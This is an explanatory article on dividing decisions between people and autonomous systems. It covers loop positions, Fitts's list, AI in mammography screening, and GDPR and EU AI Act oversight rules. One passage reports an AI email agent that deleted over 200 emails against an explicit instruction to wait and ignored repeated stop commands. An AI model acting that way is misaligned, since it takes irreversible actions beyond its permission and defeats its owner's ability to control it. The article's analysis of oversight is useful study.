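# How to divide decisions between people and autonomous systems as speed and complexity grow

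## What is being divided between people and machines

Dividing decisions between people and autonomous systems is a problem in engineering, management and law. Engineers usually call it function allocation. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without instruction at each step. Examples include autopilots, trading programs and AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Such systems rarely do a whole job alone, so someone has to settle which decisions people make and which the machine makes, what limits the machine works under, and who is responsible for the result. This becomes harder as machines act faster than people can follow and work inside systems too complex for one person to understand.

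### Performing, having authority, and answering for the result

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery (a ground-based air defence missile unit) shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit, FlightGlobal reported, so the unit was working in "autonomous mode", an air defence term meaning that the crew was operating cut off from other units. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide whether to fire, and destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 km.

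The crew was formally in charge. Separating three things that people often confuse helps show what that meant in practice. The first is who performs each function, or separable piece of the work, such as detecting an object, classifying it or firing at it. The machine detected and classified the object, and the crew decided to fire. The second is authority, the power to decide or act on a function without asking anyone else. The crew had authority to fire in self-defence, under rules of engagement that other people had written. The computer had no such authority in this engagement, but its classification was probably most of the information the crew had.

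Responsibility means having to answer, morally or legally, for the outcome. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The military charged and disciplined no one. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. One contributing factor was the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly. So the people with authority over the shot had followed their procedures, and the causes lay partly in equipment and arrangements they did not choose.

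In a smaller case in February 2026, the parts of a decision were split differently between a person and an AI agent. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue repeatedly told it to stop and finally had to end the program at the computer that hosted it. She traced the failure to context compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

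Yue kept authority over deletion, but she had given the agent the access it needed to delete, and the agent used it. She blamed herself, calling the episode a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was at fault, and quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on companies that escape blame by saying the algorithm did it.

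Writers on AI agents differ over how much a person hands over when delegating. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Agents work from vague instructions in ordinary language, it notes, which gives them more discretion over how to do the task. Someone who asks an agent to tidy an inbox, for example, also implicitly lets it decide what counts as clutter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which delegation must also assign responsibility and so settle who is accountable for outcomes. This definition is more useful for design because someone must then name the accountable party beforehand. It should not be taken to mean that responsibility passes to the machine along with the task, and in neither case above did anyone propose that the machine should answer for what happened.

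### Controls and the loop

People use controls to constrain a machine, including permissions, limits, approvals, overrides and stops. For example, a permission might let an email agent read messages but not delete them, and a limit might cap it at twenty deletions an hour. An approval holds each deletion until the owner agrees. An override lets the owner replace the agent's choice, and a stop ends the run.

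Yue had two controls over the agent, an approval rule and a way to stop it. The rule was only a sentence in the agent's working text, so it applied only as long as that sentence remained there. She could stop the agent only from one computer, and she was using a different device. If she had denied the agent permission to delete mail in the account itself, that restriction would have worked regardless of which instructions remained in its working text.

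When a person sets goals and limits, monitors, and steps in if necessary, while a machine does the direct control, engineers speak of supervisory control. An airline pilot who enters a heading and an altitude and then watches the autopilot fly them is a supervisory controller. How closely the supervisor stands to each action is usually described in terms of a loop:

| Position | What it means | Example |
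|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine cannot act until a person approves. | An agent lists emails to delete and waits for a yes. |
| On the loop | The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. | The agent deletes emails while the owner watches, with a working stop button. |
| Out of the loop | No person approves or watches the action as it happens. | The agent clears the inbox overnight while the owner sleeps. |

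One system can occupy more than one position. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe Patriot crews who engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode in both Gulf wars. The crews monitored the system, which put them on the loop. The mode worked against the missiles. Hawley and colleagues also report that misclassified tracks led to an unacceptable number of friendly-fire engagements, particularly in the 2003 war.

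The terms vary in meaning. *Trusted Autonomy* applies "human in the loop" to machines that carry out a task for a period and then stop and wait for a command, so a machine can do a good deal between stops that no one has approved. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, adds a position "over the loop" for an operator with strategic oversight but no detailed control, and one "beside the loop" for a person and a system working in partnership. The three positions in the table are enough for most purposes, provided one checks what the machine can do before a person agrees. Yue believed she was in the loop, but she no longer was once the agent lost the instruction. She was not properly on the loop either, because she had no stop that worked from her phone.

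A person's position in the loop also does not show that their approval is worth much. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had to decide before it fired, and they fired on an ally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and interface messages tell users to review and double-check, but the paper argues that the tools they would need to do so are virtually absent. It is a position paper that draws on research on both AI and earlier automation, but the inbox case closely fits its complaint.

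### Speed, complexity and volume

Whether a person can control a decision depends on the time available and the time required. The time available runs from the first sign that a decision is needed until it is too late. The time required is how long the person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. If the time required is longer, the person has formal authority over the decision but cannot exercise it.

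Speed leaves people less time to decide, while complexity means they need more, because more interacting parts, more options and harder predictions all take longer to think through. Hawley and colleagues give the two as separate reasons for automating air defence: threats approach much faster than they used to, and operations have become too demanding to run without computer support. The two problems also need different remedies. Slowing a machine down or making it pause gives a person more time, but this helps little if the person could not understand the proposed action even with a week to study it.

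Reaction time limits how quickly people can act. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) cites flight tests in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls using the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the lag in human nerves and muscles alone at about half a second, whereas a computer can correct an aircraft's flight in microseconds.

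Lags of this size rule people out of some functions entirely, but they do not explain the Tornado case, which was at least as much a problem of understanding as of speed. Even with "less than a minute", the crew had many times the 1.55 seconds that the disoriented pilots needed, which was ample time to press a button or decide not to. It was not enough time to establish what the object was when the links to other units were missing and the aircraft's identification equipment had failed.

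Volume, the number of decisions that arrive together, multiplies both pressures. Ten simultaneous decisions need ten times as much attention as one, and each can have only a tenth of the time. If checking a proposed deletion is easy and takes ten seconds, checking two hundred still takes more than half an hour.

A large group of agents can easily produce more questions than one person can answer. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, notes that OpenAI had recently run about 10,000 agents on a single problem. If each agent asked a person one question an hour, and each answer took a minute, each hour's questions would take about 167 hours to answer. Davenport thinks that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants large swarms outlawed. The figure of ten is a commentator's estimate and isn't based on an experiment. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents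 a person can oversee as an open question of span of control, the management term for how many workers one manager can effectively supervise. They expect the answer to vary with the goal, the domain and how much error the task can tolerate.

### From operating to supervising to setting goals

The question in its modern form goes back to a 1951 report that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a future air traffic control system. They asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" and sketched four possibilities. The system could be fully automatic, with no human operators. People could monitor automatic equipment and take over in an emergency. They could perform certain critical functions while machines did the rest. Or they could keep primary control, with much better displays and computing to help them. To help choose, the psychologists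 listed what people and machines each do better, which engineers still know as Fitts's list.

Fitts and colleagues were particularly wary of having people monitor machines. They wrote that people become inattentive during long inactive periods, and that someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over intelligently when the equipment fails. They recommended that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to dispute this and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it.

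The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people can lose control of a machine that acts faster than they can understand it. He rejected the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that they can always interrupt it and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. People might eventually understand any such machine, but they may take longer to do so than the machine takes to run, and criticism after the task is over comes too late to change the result. Unless understanding keeps pace with performance, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", as when a car hits a wall before the driver can react and brake.

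A stop button is not enough, because a person may not know when to press it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. In the article's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. These events are slow by human standards, but the machine and the people who could correct it still work on different time scales. Wiener held that such mismatches cause difficulty whichever side is faster.

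Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot usefully interfere with a machine once it has started, they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The article offers analogies and one working example but no measurements, so it shows how control can fail but not how often. The checkers program was far weaker than the machines the argument now applies to, but the argument depends only on machines being faster than people, not cleverer.

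Practice moved towards the supervisory role that the 1951 report had warned about. According to Hawley and colleagues, air defence gunners once fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Missiles cost too much to use that way. By the 1970s, computers were recommending which unit should engage which target, and in the early 1980s Patriot put some of the decision-making logic into the weapon system itself. The operator's job shifted from working a system against one threat at a time to managing a pool of resources. Hawley and colleagues find that this job is very different from the old one, and that the people who design and train for it do not understand it well. Cummings attributes the shift partly to the prevailing view among engineers that they should automate as much as possible and keep human interaction to a minimum.

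AI agents move the person's work further towards the start of the task, to choosing goals and limits. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports Anthropic's finding that the share of its own agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. This is one company's internal count, but it is the kind of work one would expect from Wiener's conclusion.

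### The steps of the task

The order of the work follows from these distinctions. Nobody can say whether a person has time for a decision before separating that decision from the rest of the job, and it makes little sense to grant a machine authority before knowing which decisions people must keep in any case. The steps are:

1. Split the work into functions and compare how well people and machines perform each one.
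2. Set aside the decisions that law or principle keeps for people.
3. Work out whether a person has time to understand and decide each of the others.
4. Choose how much authority to give the machine over each function.
5. Decide who acts when the person is late or wrong, and how authority passes between person and machine.
6. Set limits and stops in advance for decisions that come too fast to review.
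7. Arrange approvals for the actions that do wait for a person, without overloading the approver.
8. Keep supervisors able to step in, and test that they can.
9. Assign responsibility for what happens, among the people who use the system, the developer that builds it and the deployer that puts it to use.

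## Splitting the work into functions and comparing who does each better

Reading screening mammograms is a convenient job to split. These are X-rays of the breast, taken to look for cancer in women without symptoms. In many programmes, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the result. The work is repetitive. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

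Engineers often split a job by following information through it. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, a report on nuclear power plants, separate detecting information, assessing it and deciding on an action. Mammogram reading divides in much the same way:

| Function | What it involves | Who does it under double reading |
|---|---|---|
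| Sort | Settle how many people should read an examination | Nobody, since every examination gets two readers |
| Detect | Find regions that could be cancer | Two radiologists, separately |
| Assess | Judge how suspicious each region is | The same two radiologists |
| Decide | Recall the woman for more tests, or clear her | Each radiologist, then a conference or arbitrator if necessary |
| Act | Contact the woman and carry out the tests | Clinic staff |

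A function is separate enough to list if a different person or machine could take it over and someone could check its output independently of the rest. Sorting passes that test, but no one does it now because it is worth doing only when a machine can do it cheaply. A list copied from the existing job would therefore leave it out.

Splitting the work into functions matters because automation does not help them all equally. Oxstrand and colleagues report that more automation of many functions improves the whole system's performance, but more automation of decision-making worsens it. Judging only whether AI can "read mammograms" overall would hide such differences.

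### Three rules for assigning functions

One rule is to automate everything that technology can handle and leave the rest to people. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) attributes the term "leftover allocation" for this rule to Bailey (1982). Designers find it easiest to automate standard processes whose conditions they can define in advance, so people must handle the unusual cases, often with little support, and also monitor the machine. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job. For example, a radiologist who read only the examinations that a program could not classify would see only hard cases.

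Another rule is to compare people and machines on each function and assign it to whichever does it better. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, most methods start with this comparison and treat cost, regulation and workers' health as secondary.

The remaining rule is to minimise cost, including the cost of mistakes. If performing a function once costs *c*, the chance of an error is *p* and an error loses *L*, the expected cost is *c* + *pL*. In an invented example, a person checks an email for £1 and wrongly deletes one in 1,000, while a machine does it for 1p and wrongly deletes five in 1,000. The person's expected cost is 1 + 0.001*L* and the machine's is 0.01 + 0.005*L*. These are equal when *L* is about £250, so the machine should handle emails whose deletion would lose less than that, such as newsletters, and the person should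 handle the rest, such as contracts. This rule accounts for trade-offs that the other two ignore, but it requires a price for every error, including a missed cancer, and it assumes fixed error rates, which may change once people and machines work together.

### Fitts's list and what AI has overtaken

Fitts's list is the best-known tool for the comparison rule. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its 11 entries. Five are things that machines did better in 1951: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Machines have kept those advantages. The other six are things that people did better, and most of these have changed:

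| What people did better in 1951 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Overtaken by instruments |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Overtaken in many well-defined tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | AI agents do this too, sometimes in ways their owners would not accept |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Machines store far more, but their recall at the right moment is uneven |
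| Reasoning inductively | Overtaken on some tests |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed, because people disagree about what counts as good judgement |

Studies of mammogram reading compare people and AI at pattern perception. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI working alone outperformed human readers in reader studies, with an average AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AI's advantage depended on the cases. When the comparison used past readings of consecutively screened women, AI and people performed about equally well.

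On inductive reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which expert graders scored physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had a median score of 92% working alone, while physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. It is less clear whether people or machines are better at recall. The email agent that deleted Summer Yue's messages could store far more text than any person can remember, but it lost the crucial instruction.

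The 1951 psychologists compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. As machines surpass people on more entries in the list, the comparison rule gives people fewer functions, until it produces the same result as leftover allocation. At that point the list is not much help in deciding what people should do.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

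Cummings starts from the type of thinking that a task requires, using a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and then asks how uncertain the situation is. Aviation provides the examples:

- **Skill** means trained, nearly automatic responses that correct the difference between the actual and the intended state, such as holding an aircraft on its heading and altitude. This is the best candidate for automation if the sensors are reliable.
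- **Rules** cover procedures, such as finding and following the right checklist when an engine warning light comes on. A machine may do this if the rules are well established and tested, but it has to pick the right procedure first.
- **Knowledge** is needed when someone must form a plan from an understanding of how things work. In 2009 the captain of US Airways flight 1549 lost engine power and had to choose between trying for an airport and landing on the Hudson River. Cummings would let machines organise and filter information here.
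- **Expertise**, which Cummings added, comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more of it than one who has flown thousands of hours without any. Cummings leaves the reasoning to people, with machines assisting.

Uncertainty can make a task too hard for a machine even when the thinking is simple. Planning a route is mostly rule-following, and computers do it quickly, but the route that seems best may be useless if the planner has no information about an accident or a storm. In the Air France 447 crash, also in 2009, ice in the speed sensors produced false readings, and the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. One event can also contain several types of task. While the captain of flight 1549 chose to land on the river, the computers trimmed the aircraft and held the ideal gliding speed, which is difficult for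 a pilot to maintain by hand.

Cummings's judgments of particular technologies are out of date. In 2014 computer vision lagged far behind human sight, and knowledge-based reasoning was, for the time being, "outside the realm of computers". The mammogram and GPT-4 results show how much that has changed. The questions about sensors and uncertainty are still useful because a designer can ask them about any machine. For a mammogram program, they would include whether the clinic's X-ray equipment produces images like those the program was trained on, and whether the recall decision depends on a patient's history that the images do not contain.

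### Objections to comparing people with machines

Jordan (1963) accepted the facts in every version of Fitts's list but, as de Winter and Dodou report, objected to treating people and machines as comparable at all. A comparison has to describe both in the same terms. In practice these are terms used for machines, such as speed, capacity and error rate, and they make people look like poor machines. Jordan and many later critics held that people and machines complement each other, so designers should study the two in combination.

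In double reading, breast screening programmes employ a second radiologist because that person may catch what the first missed, not because they are better. If each reader misses a quarter of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only one cancer in sixteen gets past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second reader adds nothing. A program that is slightly worse than a radiologist could be the more useful second reader if its mistakes are different, and ranking readers by individual performance would not measure this benefit. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

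Dekker and Woods (2002) went further and rejected function allocation altogether. They denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that would let a designer swap one for the other without changing the rest of the work. In their view, automating a function changes what people do and creates new, often unexpected, strengths and weaknesses. They wanted developers to stop asking "who does what" and work on making automated systems good "team players".

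An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews shows the kind of change that Dekker and Woods meant. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They were still supposed to search the whole image, but with the AI they also had to work out what the absence of a prompt meant. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the 39% figure can't be applied to ordinary screening, but the effect is in the direction that Dekker and Woods predicted.

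### Five requirements for an allocation

Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements that any allocation of work should meet, but they offer no formula for the best one. Their approach is a more practical response to the critics than giving up the question.

1. *Each performer can do every function it receives.* This is where the comparison method belongs. Feigh and Pritchett complain that designers often judge machines only under expected conditions, which is a lower standard than they would apply to a human colleague.
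2. *Each performer can do its whole set of functions together.* A low average workload can hide short peaks. Automatic flight systems usually reduce a crew's work, but when a controller suddenly changes the route, the crew may have to reprogram the system while answering the controller and finding new charts.
3. *The allocation needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork.* Every split creates extra work, since someone has to pass on information, wait for others to finish and deal with interruptions. Authority that does not match responsibility adds monitoring on top.
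4. *The allocation suits the way the work unfolds.* If a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its thrust, a change of speed by the throttle also alters the pitch, and the pilot has to compensate. The two functions look separate on a list, but they are physically connected.
5. *Someone chooses the allocation deliberately and early.* Once the technology exists, redesigning it is expensive, and organisations tend to cover the problem with procedures and training.

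Comparing performers one function at a time can check only the first requirement. Workload peaks and interruptions show up when the work is running or being simulated. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA, Johnson simulated four ways of dividing the work of an airliner's arrival and approach, from highly automated to mostly manual. The eight measures included workload, interruptions and the coherence of each performer's set of functions, but the pilot was a computer model. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, add that improving one such measure may worsen another, so designers need to examine them together.

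### What survives of the comparison method

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory. They see its purpose as explaining which functions get automated, and they argue that it captures the main regularity, which is that people automate a function when a machine does it better and otherwise have little reason to. They concede that the list leaves out fatigue, motivation, learning, individual differences and the organisation around the work, but reply that more detailed models tend to apply only to narrow cases and often haven't been tested outside laboratories.

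That is a fair defence of a theory, but a designer needs a method, and comparison works best as a filter. It can rule out people or machines that cannot do a function well enough, and it can show where a machine is worth trying. For the comparison to be useful, the designer has to specify the version of the machine, use cases that the organisation really sees, and repeat the comparison when either changes. Comparison cannot determine the final arrangement, because that depends on whether people and machines make the same mistakes and how people behave once they see the machine's output.

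### How well people and AI perform together

In experiments, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, contrary to Cummings's claim that a person and a computer as a team are "far more powerful than either alone". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

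The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
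| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain both rows, but they did not test it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss on tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to show a gain on tasks where they created something (*g* = 0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, which is what function allocation is supposed to do. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but it came from four results and could easily be due to chance.

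The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

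Experiments that divided the labour, for instance by giving people and AI different sub-tasks, had better results on both measures. This is the most direct evidence so far for splitting a job into functions, but it is weak. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they examined. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The pooled experiments also do not establish longer-term effects such as loss of skill.

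A designer needs to measure how well the person alone, the machine alone and the two together perform on the same cases. In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without the last figure, the model would have seemed of little use. Sánchez tentatively suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked region on a mammogram by looking at it. If so, AI should combine better with people in screening, and a large trial has tested that combination.

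### Two ways of reading a mammogram

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of dividing the work. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, the AI helped with detection and sorted the examinations by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

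Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

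The saving in work came mostly from sorting the examinations. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% had two readers, the average fell from 2 readings per examination to 1.1, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The gain in detection is harder to interpret. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also changed sorting and detection together, so it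 cannot show how much each contributed, and it had no group in which the AI read alone.

Other trials have divided the same job differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that in ScreenTrustCAD one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In a Korean study where one radiologist normally read each mammogram, adding AI raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review averages the results of these two studies and the Swedish trial but advises against using the average, because each study addressed a different question. The effect of AI has to be estimated separately for each way of dividing the work.

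ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI without a radiologist. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, which the researchers counted as no worse. Detection rates alone therefore give no clear reason to keep a person on every examination. A programme that wants to do so needs another reason, such as the handling of unusual cases or a principle that a person should make the decision.

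## Setting aside the decisions that law or principle keeps for people

Some decisions stay with people however well a machine performs. A program might predict reoffending more accurately than any judge, and many people would still object to it sentencing defendants. Comparing error rates makes sense when all that matters is whether the decision is right. In a criminal court it also matters who decides, and whether the defendant can answer them. Designers need to set such decisions aside before comparing performance. Otherwise the question will come up again with each better version of the machine, and people may eventually lose the decision without anyone having chosen to give it up.

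An objection to a machine making a decision is one of principle if people would still object to a machine that never made mistakes. If they would stop objecting, their concern is accuracy, and the decision belongs in the comparison of people and machines.

### Four grounds for keeping a decision

Legitimacy is the right to decide on behalf of others. It comes from election, appointment or consent, not from skill. An economist who could set better tax rates than parliament still has no right to set them, and the same is true of a program.

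A right to be heard means that people affected by a decision can put their case to someone who can understand it and change the result. Accountability requires someone who can give reasons for the decision and face the consequences, which is hard for a person who only passed on a machine's answer.

The remaining reason for keeping a decision with people is that its consequences can't be undone. Unlike the other three, this reason partly concerns performance. In the cost rule *c* + *pL*, the loss *L* from a mistaken nuclear launch is so large that the answer depends almost entirely on the chance of error *p*, which nobody can measure by trial. Better evidence could weaken this reason, but it would not affect the other three.

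The ground determines what the person has to be able to do:

| Ground | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A mandate from the people the decision binds | Passing a law |
| Right to be heard | Time to listen and the power to change the result | Refusing someone a benefit |
| Accountability | Enough understanding to give reasons | Sentencing an offender |
| Stakes that nobody can undo | Time to doubt the machine's information, and the power to refuse | Launching a nuclear weapon |

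### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

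An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These requirements protect the right to be heard, but they still allow a machine to make the original decision if human intervention is available afterwards.

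The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer could have a clerk click "confirm" on every automatic rejection and say that a person decided. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which state that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed another way around the limits on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained only in general terms and maintained that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision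 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, only the bank would have made a decision, and it could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Under the judgment, what determines the outcome matters more than who signs the decision. The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the judgment to apply, so a bank that departs from the score in, say, one case in ten cannot be sure whether it is covered.

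### Oversight under the EU AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly allows systems that it classes as high-risk to produce decisions or recommendations, but people must be able to oversee the systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas.

Article 14 puts this duty on developers, whom the Act calls providers. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

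1. understand what the system can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

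Summer Yue's email agent shows why the ability to stop a system needs checking in practice, although email agents are not normally high-risk systems. Her agent could be stopped, but not from the device she was holding. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work where they consider it disproportionate.

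Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. In many cases, deployers must also tell people that the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

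None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rules for standalone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives a standards committee time to work out how developers can comply. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how a company should meet the requirement. Article 26 describes the qualities the overseer needs, but it lets the deployer choose the person, the workload and the time allowed for each case. Those choices largely determine whether the overseer can do in practice what Article 14 describes.

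### Weapons under US policy

The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Every weapon with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

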